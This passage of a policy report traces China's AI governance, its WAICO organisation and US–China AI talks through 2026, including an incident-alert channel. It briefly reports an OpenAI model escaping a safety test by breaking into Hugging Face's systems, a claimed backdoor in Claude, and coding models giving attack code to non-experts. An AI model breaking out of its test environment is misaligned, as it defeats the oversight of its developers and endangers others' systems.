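China's 2023 initiative, as quoted by MIRI, supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. China later founded such an institution, WAICO, outside that framework. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative.

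WAICO's founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and reportedly Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. The United States is not a member, so WAICO's decisions about safety can do little about a race between American and Chinese laboratories.

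### Wider participation or Chinese leadership?

Guterres said in Shanghai that every nation needs a seat at the table. Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory, and the first AI safety summits invited fewer than 30 governments. WAICO offers membership to governments that were not invited, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. This is a useful but modest number, averaging 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred countries.

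Others see WAICO as a bid for influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina, describes it as a way for China to compete with the United States over global governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology were not especially successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries join before she calls this one different. Some Chinese commentators also treat the organisation as a success against the United States. According to Asia Times, they claimed in July 2026 that the Trump administration wanted talks on AI partly because China had just won over 28 partners.

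Fewer prominent Americans now attend, which is some evidence that the audience has narrowed. Thome notes that none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials who spoke between 2019 and 2025, such as Musk, Hinton and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, came in 2026, although one person on the list, Henry Kissinger, had died in 2023. The decline on the main stage is real, but it is much less obvious among people who work on AI safety. The safety forums still attracted well-known foreigners, some of whom took part by video.

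Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to compete with the UN, but that its work on training and computing power could fit well with a fund the UN has proposed. He recommends that Western governments ask for observer status instead of boycotting it. Observer status would have few downsides and would let them see whether the other members have any real say, a good test being whether those members can adopt a rule that Beijing opposes.

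China's commitment to openness is also uncertain. While Xi was praising open source, news agencies reported that his government was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. By late October the government had introduced new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. An end to those releases would matter to any country that has built its services on Chinese models.

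Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance opened at WAIC in 2025. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), written by scholars there, argues that cooperation should help developing countries build their own capacity and not create "new forms of technological dependency". It also praises Malaysia's "sovereign" AI system, which runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models.

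## Official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States has not joined WAICO, so it mostly discusses AI risks with China directly, and these talks have been irregular. Officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and the next in September 2026. Between those meetings, the two countries' only substantive agreement was one sentence about nuclear weapons. Scientists had no formal seat in the talks, but scholars met foreign colleagues beforehand and published suggestions for the agenda.

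### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) treats this as the start of the official channel. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that the leaders would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

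Private experts had been talking for months by then. The Financial Times later reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of both governments. The Bletchley summit and the first IDAIS meeting had also just taken place, so it is impossible to tell which of these contacts, if any, persuaded the two leaders.

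The government talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. Officials from China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator also took part.

The two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. A week before the talks, the US had revoked some of the licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

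The two countries cooperated more easily that year on non-binding UN resolutions, where they had less to give up. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. In April 2024, the Brookings–Tsinghua participants had agreed on the nuclear principle.

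The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general could follow it and still rely on AI to detect an incoming missile, choose targets or recommend a response, and a wrong warning from such a system could lead a human to make a terrible decision. The two leaders did not define control or arrange any way to verify it. Since neither country is known to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, they probably gave up little by making the promise, but it gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

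### The lapse of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he signed a new one that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for tighter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations.

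DeepSeek's R1 model, released on the day Trump took office, also made the race look closer. It performed nearly as well as the best American systems and seemed to cost much less, and many in Washington took it as a reason to move faster. A trade war followed in the spring.

The governments planned a second round of the Geneva talks, but it did not take place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but did not restart the dialogue. For a while, American policy on AI and China was mainly about exports, and in December Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence.

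### Back to talks in Beijing

Some Chinese scholars pressed for the official talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called directly for this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) includes both appeals, along with several proposals that Chinese experts published during the week of Trump's visit to Beijing.

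The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model was a more immediate cause of the American interest. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering talks on three risks: unexpected failures of frontier models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models. Fudan University cites this report and Reuters' finding that both sides' trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject.

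After Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, but gave no details of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks meant to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. That aim is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of releasing models for anyone to download. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

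Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two sides' accounts of the whole summit and found that the White House presented a set of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu thinks this ambiguity was useful to both. The same could be said of the AI dialogue, since it was easier for them to announce it than to agree on its purpose.

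Before the summit, the Fudan scholars also noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was missing from an early list of the business leaders travelling with Trump. They took this to mean that chip controls would remain a difficult subject. Chip controls did remain difficult, although Huang went to Beijing.

### A summer of new models and accusations

Bessent had expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

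In her article of 3 September, Xiao of Tsinghua described what happened in between. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which came close enough to the best American models to shock Silicon Valley. Americans then argued over whether Chinese companies had "distilled" leading US models, meaning trained new models on their answers. Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

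In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington.

The best argument for talks came from an incident that same summer. The OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it, according to Xiao. She took this as evidence that countries need each other's help when AI fails. It is somewhat weak evidence for official talks, because anyone could download the Chinese model and no government had to cooperate. But the incident did show that serious trouble could begin in an ordinary safety test, without an attacker.

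### The first dialogue, inside the trade talks

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Bessent wanted more openness between the world's two leading AI powers. China's state news agency confirmed only that the two officials had discussed AI issues. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

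Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to Caixin, a Chinese business magazine. The Fudan scholars had predicted in May that a dialogue run by trade teams would move towards export controls, while some American analysts had recommended keeping them out.

The talks continued until 23 September, and the next day a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats had already met in Geneva, outside that mechanism. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) later explained that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue. AI was the seventh of ten items in that explanation, after tariffs, coal, investment, farm products and financial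 services.

He and Bessent have more political influence than the officials who met in Geneva, and their teams meet often, but neither man runs an organisation that tests AI models. The ministry named no scientist or laboratory in its explanation, so it is unclear how technical knowledge reaches the negotiators.

### Two texts of one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the evening of Friday the 25th, the White House released a fact sheet that included an agreement on AI, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which came out on Friday before the fact sheet, described the visit as having produced nothing formal on AI.

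| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The wording is otherwise almost identical, so negotiators very probably worked from one draft and each government then put in its own name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use his term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation both use "AI" throughout.

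The difference between the two texts could affect which failures get reported. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while scientists reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent, and the White House text would not clearly contradict this. Under the Chinese text, almost any AI failure could qualify for reporting.

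The difference in dates is smaller. Read strictly, "by November" might mean before the month began, but the commerce ministry gave the deadline as the end of November, which roughly fits both versions.

The governments also disagreed about how far the dialogue should go. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kratsios wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). China had founded WAICO ten weeks earlier, so it was already pursuing at least some of the global governance that Kratsios wanted to prevent.

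### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This went further than the September agreement, which did not mention testing.

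On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, with measures that also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xiao had asked that neither government take such a step just before a dialogue. The presidents still met three days later, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, and were conspicuously friendly. Michelle Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

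Trump publicly opposed global rules that might hold back AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, makes it possible to compare:

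- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target. The other two might cover only the order to begin an attack, after which machines could do the rest. Involvement is also a weaker word than control, which Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had already warned that much human oversight of weapons amounts to formal approval. However, the new sentence covers all weapons, while the Lima sentence covered only nuclear ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government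 had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, saying the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's public remarks that day, and Bessent did not use the phrase in the remarks Reuters reported. According to the same article, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

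It is not clear whether the promised November round, which was still due on 17 November, took place. In his remarks after Shenzhen, as Reuters reported them, Bessent described only one new result on AI, the military understanding, and did not mention a separate AI meeting, an exchange of testing methods or a working alert channel. The presidents' own conversation may have served as the round. Officials may also have met without announcing it, since the September dialogue took place inside trade talks and became public mainly through a commerce ministry press conference.

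### What the scholars had proposed

Several Chinese proposals resemble what the governments later did.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Revive the official AI dialogue | Zhao Hai, January 2026 | Agreed to do so in May |
| Cooperate on catastrophic risks | Fu Ying, February 2026 | Agreed to discuss "risks and benefits", without naming catastrophic risk |
| Share information about AI incidents | Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong (Fudan), May 2026 | Agreed on a channel in September |
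| Exchange methods of testing models | Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | Not in the September texts; Bessent expected it in November |
| Extend the nuclear principle to other nuclear powers and give it operational detail | Sun Chenghao, May 2026 | Neither; Bessent described a broader principle, also without detail |
| Name emergency contact points and form a technical working group | Xiao, September 2026 | No public agreement |
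| Include developing countries | Cai, May 2026 | Not part of the bilateral dialogue |

The incident channel is the closest match to the Chinese proposals, but the United States proposed it in the September talks. Officials in Trump's team had told Reuters before the May summit that the two countries needed a way to communicate to avoid accidental conflict, and American scholars at Brookings had recommended that the countries notify each other of incidents. Chinese and American experts had discussed such ideas for years, so by 2026 nobody could claim them as theirs alone. The Chinese proposals may have made the channel easier for Beijing to accept, because officials could point to respected advisers who had already argued for one.

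Cai also wrote that China would not accept being drawn into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She did not want AI security to become a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. A joint test of models would have to overcome the first objection, and Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors would face the second.

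The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on 13 May that used the International AI Safety Report to argue that the abilities of general-purpose AI were advancing fast. The essay warned that loss of control could cause trouble in several areas at once, including nuclear, biological and financial security. Chinese scientists had helped with the report, so the essay is a traceable link from the scientific meetings to analysts whose work Chinese security officials probably read, though it is not a statement of China's negotiating position.

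Xiao acknowledged that Beijing had long asked for technical engagement in place of politicised talks but had not publicly set out what it wanted to discuss, so the Americans were shaping much of the agenda.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, and much about it is still undefined.

Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. By November he was speaking of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. The agreed texts contain neither condition. The choice affects cases like the escape at OpenAI, which a US official might have treated as a crime or a commercial accident. Washington would probably have had to warn Beijing about it under a rule on serious incidents, but could have argued either way under a rule on national security.

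Xiao's longer list of suitable subjects included unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large failures in critical infrastructure, major cyber events involving AI, and notices about vulnerabilities. Chinese analysts reported a flaw in Claude that summer, and their report added to the quarrel. With an agreed procedure for such notices, they could have told the Americans privately first.

Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He can hardly staff it themselves. The obvious technical body on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, the department that also writes the chip controls. On the Chinese side, several bodies test models, and none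 clearly represents them all. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities know most about frontier AI, while only governments can manage a crisis. She therefore suggested starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Without that habit, an alert about AI would be particularly hard to interpret, because the sender may not yet know whether a model has malfunctioned or someone has used it for an attack, and the receiver may suspect that the alert is a cover story.

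Another difficulty is that each government relies on its companies to learn what has happened. A laboratory that reports a dangerous failure may expect the news to reach a foreign rival within hours. Unless the rules limit what the governments pass on, companies will have a reason to report late or vaguely.

### What opened and closed the channel

It would be natural to expect that new chip controls ended the talks and that concessions restarted them. The dates do not show this.

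| Meeting | Result on AI | Chip and technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks | The US had tightened chip controls a month earlier |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | The US had revoked Huawei suppliers' licences a week earlier |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | The US added new controls two weeks later |
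| Busan, October 2025 | AI named as an area for cooperation | The US agreed to suspend a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Licensed sales of the H200 chip were allowed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Kept off the AI agenda |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | The US had tightened controls three days earlier |

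Three of the seven meetings followed new American restrictions by a month or less, and China attended each time. The long gap came after a change of government in Washington. The meeting in Busan, where the United States made a concession, produced only a general remark about AI. Controls may still have made the talks less productive, which the number of meetings cannot measure. The Chinese delegation spent some of its time in Geneva complaining about the controls.

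DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 made Americans more anxious about Chinese competition, while Mythos and the OpenAI escape gave both governments a danger they could discuss without blaming each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Fudan scholars, accepts that talks on AI security help relations but also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish US think tank, expects such dialogues to produce a lot of process but little substance.

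The record up to Shenzhen gives that criticism considerable support. In three years the two governments agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons, one apparently broader principle about military decisions, and a channel whose rules they have not published, though the pace has increased, since the last two came in 2026. Leaders' meetings have driven nearly all of this progress, so its speed and durability depend on how well the two presidents get on.

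The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks, and a failure over tariffs could end it. In September the two countries extended their tariff truce only to 10 January 2027. While that deadline stands, Bessent and He have more urgent business than AI. The truce is one of the open questions for Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

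## Why the engagement turned to catastrophic risk

By November 2026 China's leaders were speaking in public about loss of control, and Chinese officials were discussing AI incidents with Americans. The State Council had planned for neither in 2017. Three plausible explanations for the change are compatible, but each implies something different about who would have spoken up, where and when.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
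|---|---|
| Stronger models changed scientists' minds | Concern rises soon after major releases, including among people with few foreign contacts |
| Ideas spread through foreign contact | People with foreign contacts speak first, and Chinese institutions resemble earlier foreign ones |
| The state wanted a voice in global rules | Activity is greatest where foreigners can see it, and costs little at home |

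### Scientists first, officials later

Sheehan, writing in August 2024, described a change that began among scientists and reached the leadership late. Andrew Yao started to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, and Gao Wen coauthored the paper on catastrophic AGI a year later. After ChatGPT's release, such warnings became more frequent and urgent. The professors could pass them to officials through their advisory posts, and from October 2023 the leadership's own statements became clearer.

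Sheehan was fairly sure that the scientists were worried about catastrophic risk, but not that the officials were. Chinese diplomats had often complained that other countries might shut China out of international rule-making, so the government had a reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not it feared the risks described there. He suggested watching for a new institution with real responsibility for frontier safety. CnAISDA only partly meets that description.

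His account puts events in broadly the right order but starts slightly late. Zhao Tingyang published his essay on superintelligence in 2018, and BAAI's principles mentioned the subject in 2019.

### The effect of stronger models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within seven months BAAI had held its safety forum and several Chinese scientists had signed the statement on extinction. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, did not sign it, but according to the first issue of AI Safety in China, he also warned about loss of control that summer.

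Official documents followed more slowly. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second AI Safety Governance Framework as a response to a year of technical change, especially the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In the preface to the third version, TC260 gives similar reasons for the revision: models can plan longer tasks, agents now carry out work as well as answer questions, and AI is automating cyberattacks.

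Agencies moved fastest when a risky product became popular in China. In early 2026 many people there began using OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national cybersecurity response team followed with its own warning in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide a week later, according to Concordia AI. The agencies were worried about leaked data, malicious plugins and misinformation. The episode is good evidence that officials pay attention to widely used products, but it does little to show that they fear a catastrophe.

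Stronger models can explain why the concern spread, but not how it began. The science ministry's committee wrote its clause on human control in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. If the committee was mainly thinking of apps that pressure users, the clause is not a real counterexample, but that objection doesn't apply to Gao's paper from the same year. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might explain Gao's paper, but Zhao's essay was written before GPT-3 came out.

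Although ChatGPT made Yao more worried about human survival, it made Chinese officials worry about falling behind. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese AI policy (2025). The economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and the leadership wanted Chinese companies to catch up.

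Even some of the scientists did not think better models had brought AGI closer. In a lecture in December 2025, Zhang Ya-Qin estimated that fully autonomous AGI was still 15 to 20 years away. But he said the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium.

### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

Much happened in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but most of it was already under way before the release. The Chinese companies' safety commitments, the first governance framework and Zeng Yi's slide about a national network all dated from the last four months of 2024. According to Concordia AI, Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum on 21 January that a driver without working brakes cannot accelerate with confidence, and promised that China would not join reckless competition over AI. His staff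 had almost certainly prepared the speech before anyone in Beijing knew how much attention R1 would attract.

R1 changed Beijing's opinion of Chinese technology. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met both Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use the model. Singer and colleagues suggest that this could make leaders more attentive to risk. Most Chinese people cannot easily use the leading American models, so the party might see a dangerous model built in China as a more immediate problem than one built in California.

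If so, Chinese testers should have started looking harder for dangerous abilities that spring, but CAICT published less about them. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had tested models for a desire for power and hostility to humanity. Its update of 8 May 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), as Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The second governance framework, which came out in September, nearly eight months after R1, is better evidence for an effect.

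The Carnegie Endowment places R1 in a longer cycle in which China's leaders loosen controls to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten them when they feel strong. This cycle explains the 2021 clause better than ChatGPT's later release does. The science ministry's committee wrote the clause when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the party was disciplining its technology industry.

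The cycle does not fit 2023 and 2024 well. The leadership felt behind in those years and relaxed its rules, yet Chinese warnings about catastrophe multiplied. After DeepSeek released R1, the leadership regained confidence while the economy was still weak, but the new controls had little to do with catastrophic risk. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened people who wanted to invest in DeepSeek, some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports, and regulators required labels on AI-generated content. The cycle may help explain when Beijing is ready to regulate, but not why anyone there would worry about engineered pathogens or AI models escaping human control.

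### Contact with foreign colleagues

CnAISDA and the Chinese company commitments followed foreign models, as Singer and colleagues would expect if ideas about AI safety spread through foreign contact. Yao, the most eminent of the scientists, spent 30 years at American universities before returning to China in 2004.

Officials use foreign research too. A 2025 CAICT report on AI governance, whose four authors included people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, cited Stanford's AI Index and a German laboratory's work on getting around models' safeguards. Ding takes these citations as a sign of how closely Chinese policymakers follow debates abroad.

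Some of the vocabulary may also have come from outside China. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that the Tsinghua team in the Brookings dialogue found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing and had to build one from the ordinary meaning of "control". This is only weak evidence that the idea was foreign, since people can fear something for years before anyone defines it.

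The clearest example is Zeng's work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The two were coauthors in 2020, and in November 2025 they led a report for the World Internet Conference with contributions from about 40 experts. In it, they warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting a model's deployment in an emergency. The conference belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, so a British-based academic had helped write a report for the Chinese regulator's own event. However, Concordia AI reports that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

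Contact is also partly a result of concern, because foreign organisers look for Chinese scientists who already take the risks seriously. A list of participants is therefore not evidence that the meetings persuaded them. The earliest Chinese writers on these risks could read about them in Nick Bostrom's book without being invited to a meeting.

The events of 2025 fit this explanation less well. After Washington turned away from safety, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, revised the company commitments and wrote about catastrophic risk in more detail than before. If they had been following a foreign trend, they should have lost interest. Singer and colleagues could reply that the ideas were established in China by then and no longer depended on American support. That is reasonable, but it makes their argument hard to disprove, since both imitation and independence would support it.

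### A voice in global rules

A government that mainly wanted influence would be eager to attend meetings but slow to restrict its own companies. CnAISDA, which holds meetings but tests no models, fits this description closely. The growth of Chinese activity after Washington changed its policy also fits, because the American retreat left more room for China to lead. This second point needs some caution, since Chinese experts had planned CnAISDA while Biden was still president.

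The arguments of September 2026 also support this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development in an essay that also described a race between democracies and authoritarian governments. China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as "fearmongering", according to Lee. But OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a short AI-generated summary, reports that in June Premier Li Qiang had warned a conference in Dalian that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation. Beijing could accept that the risk was real and still reject a plan from an American company that cast China as the opponent. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concludes that China wants an equal part in setting the standards.

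This explanation fits less well with documents that the government wrote for its own officials. Sheehan and Singer considered whether the second governance framework was diplomacy, since it had an official English translation and TC260 had presented the first version as a way to carry out Xi's global initiative. They concluded that its main audience was domestic. The regulator released it during China's domestic Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and ten days after the release TC260 was already recruiting organisations to turn part of it into a standard. The national emergency plan, to which the government added AI in February 2025, was also written mainly for a domestic audience.

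A wish for influence does not explain the choice of catastrophic risk as the subject either. Most governments want help building AI more than protection from superintelligence. China knew this, and the initiative it took to the UN that September was for spreading AI through the economy. It could have sought a leading role on that basis alone.

Judging by the dates, different explanations probably apply to different people. Books and foreign colleagues probably influenced the few who were worried before 2022, while better AI models probably prompted the much larger number who spoke up afterwards. The state's ambitions explain why officials let these people represent China abroad, and perhaps encouraged them to.

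### The objection about political control

All three explanations assume that Chinese officials who speak of AI *anquan* have roughly the same dangers in mind as foreign scientists. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disputes this, and names Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's Jack Clark among those who see Chinese and Western views converging.

Colville's main evidence is the regulator's standards of March 2025, which require a developer to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the safety commitments in December contributed to the standards. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised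 government policy instead, and the third recommended some but added government-sponsored ones.

Later evidence supports Colville. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, cites a July 2026 study which found that political requirements had become more common in China's technical standards for generative AI. Colville adds that some safety researchers consider AI-assisted authoritarian rule a catastrophic risk in its own right. On that view, the standards help create a danger that safety work is supposed to prevent.

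This is a strong argument against the view that China and the West want the same thing, but it does not show that Chinese officials ignore other dangers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the second framework's aims were national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A government that cares above all about staying in charge therefore has its own reason to fear such a system.

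Beijing may also be too confident that it could stop a rogue AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that it could respond by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. But cutting the power in China would not shut down a system that had already copied itself to servers abroad.

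### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

The best evidence of how a Chinese institution weighs these dangers against each other is a 58-page report that CAICT published on 24 November 2025. CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI describes the results:

- High priority: severe and likely harms that already occur in existing systems.
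- Medium: leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries, which are common but less severe.
- Medium to low: AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control, which is extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.
- Low: for example, problems in applications that are still at the experimental stage.

A danger that has not yet appeared scores badly on two of these three criteria, however severe it would be. The *Science* paper's case for early preparation does not depend on the danger being likely in the near term. CAICT accepted part of that case and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

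CAICT itself focused on a more immediate risk, the misuse of coding models. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT did not discuss biological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken about it that July. CAICT also observed that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks, and Chinese tests on compliance with domestic laws and values.

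The ranking is hard to reconcile with a general change of mind. Two CAICT employees had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai only four months earlier. However, CAICT's view may still change, since it added loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Low likelihood was one of its main reasons for the ranking, so the escape of an OpenAI model that summer gave it reason to reconsider.

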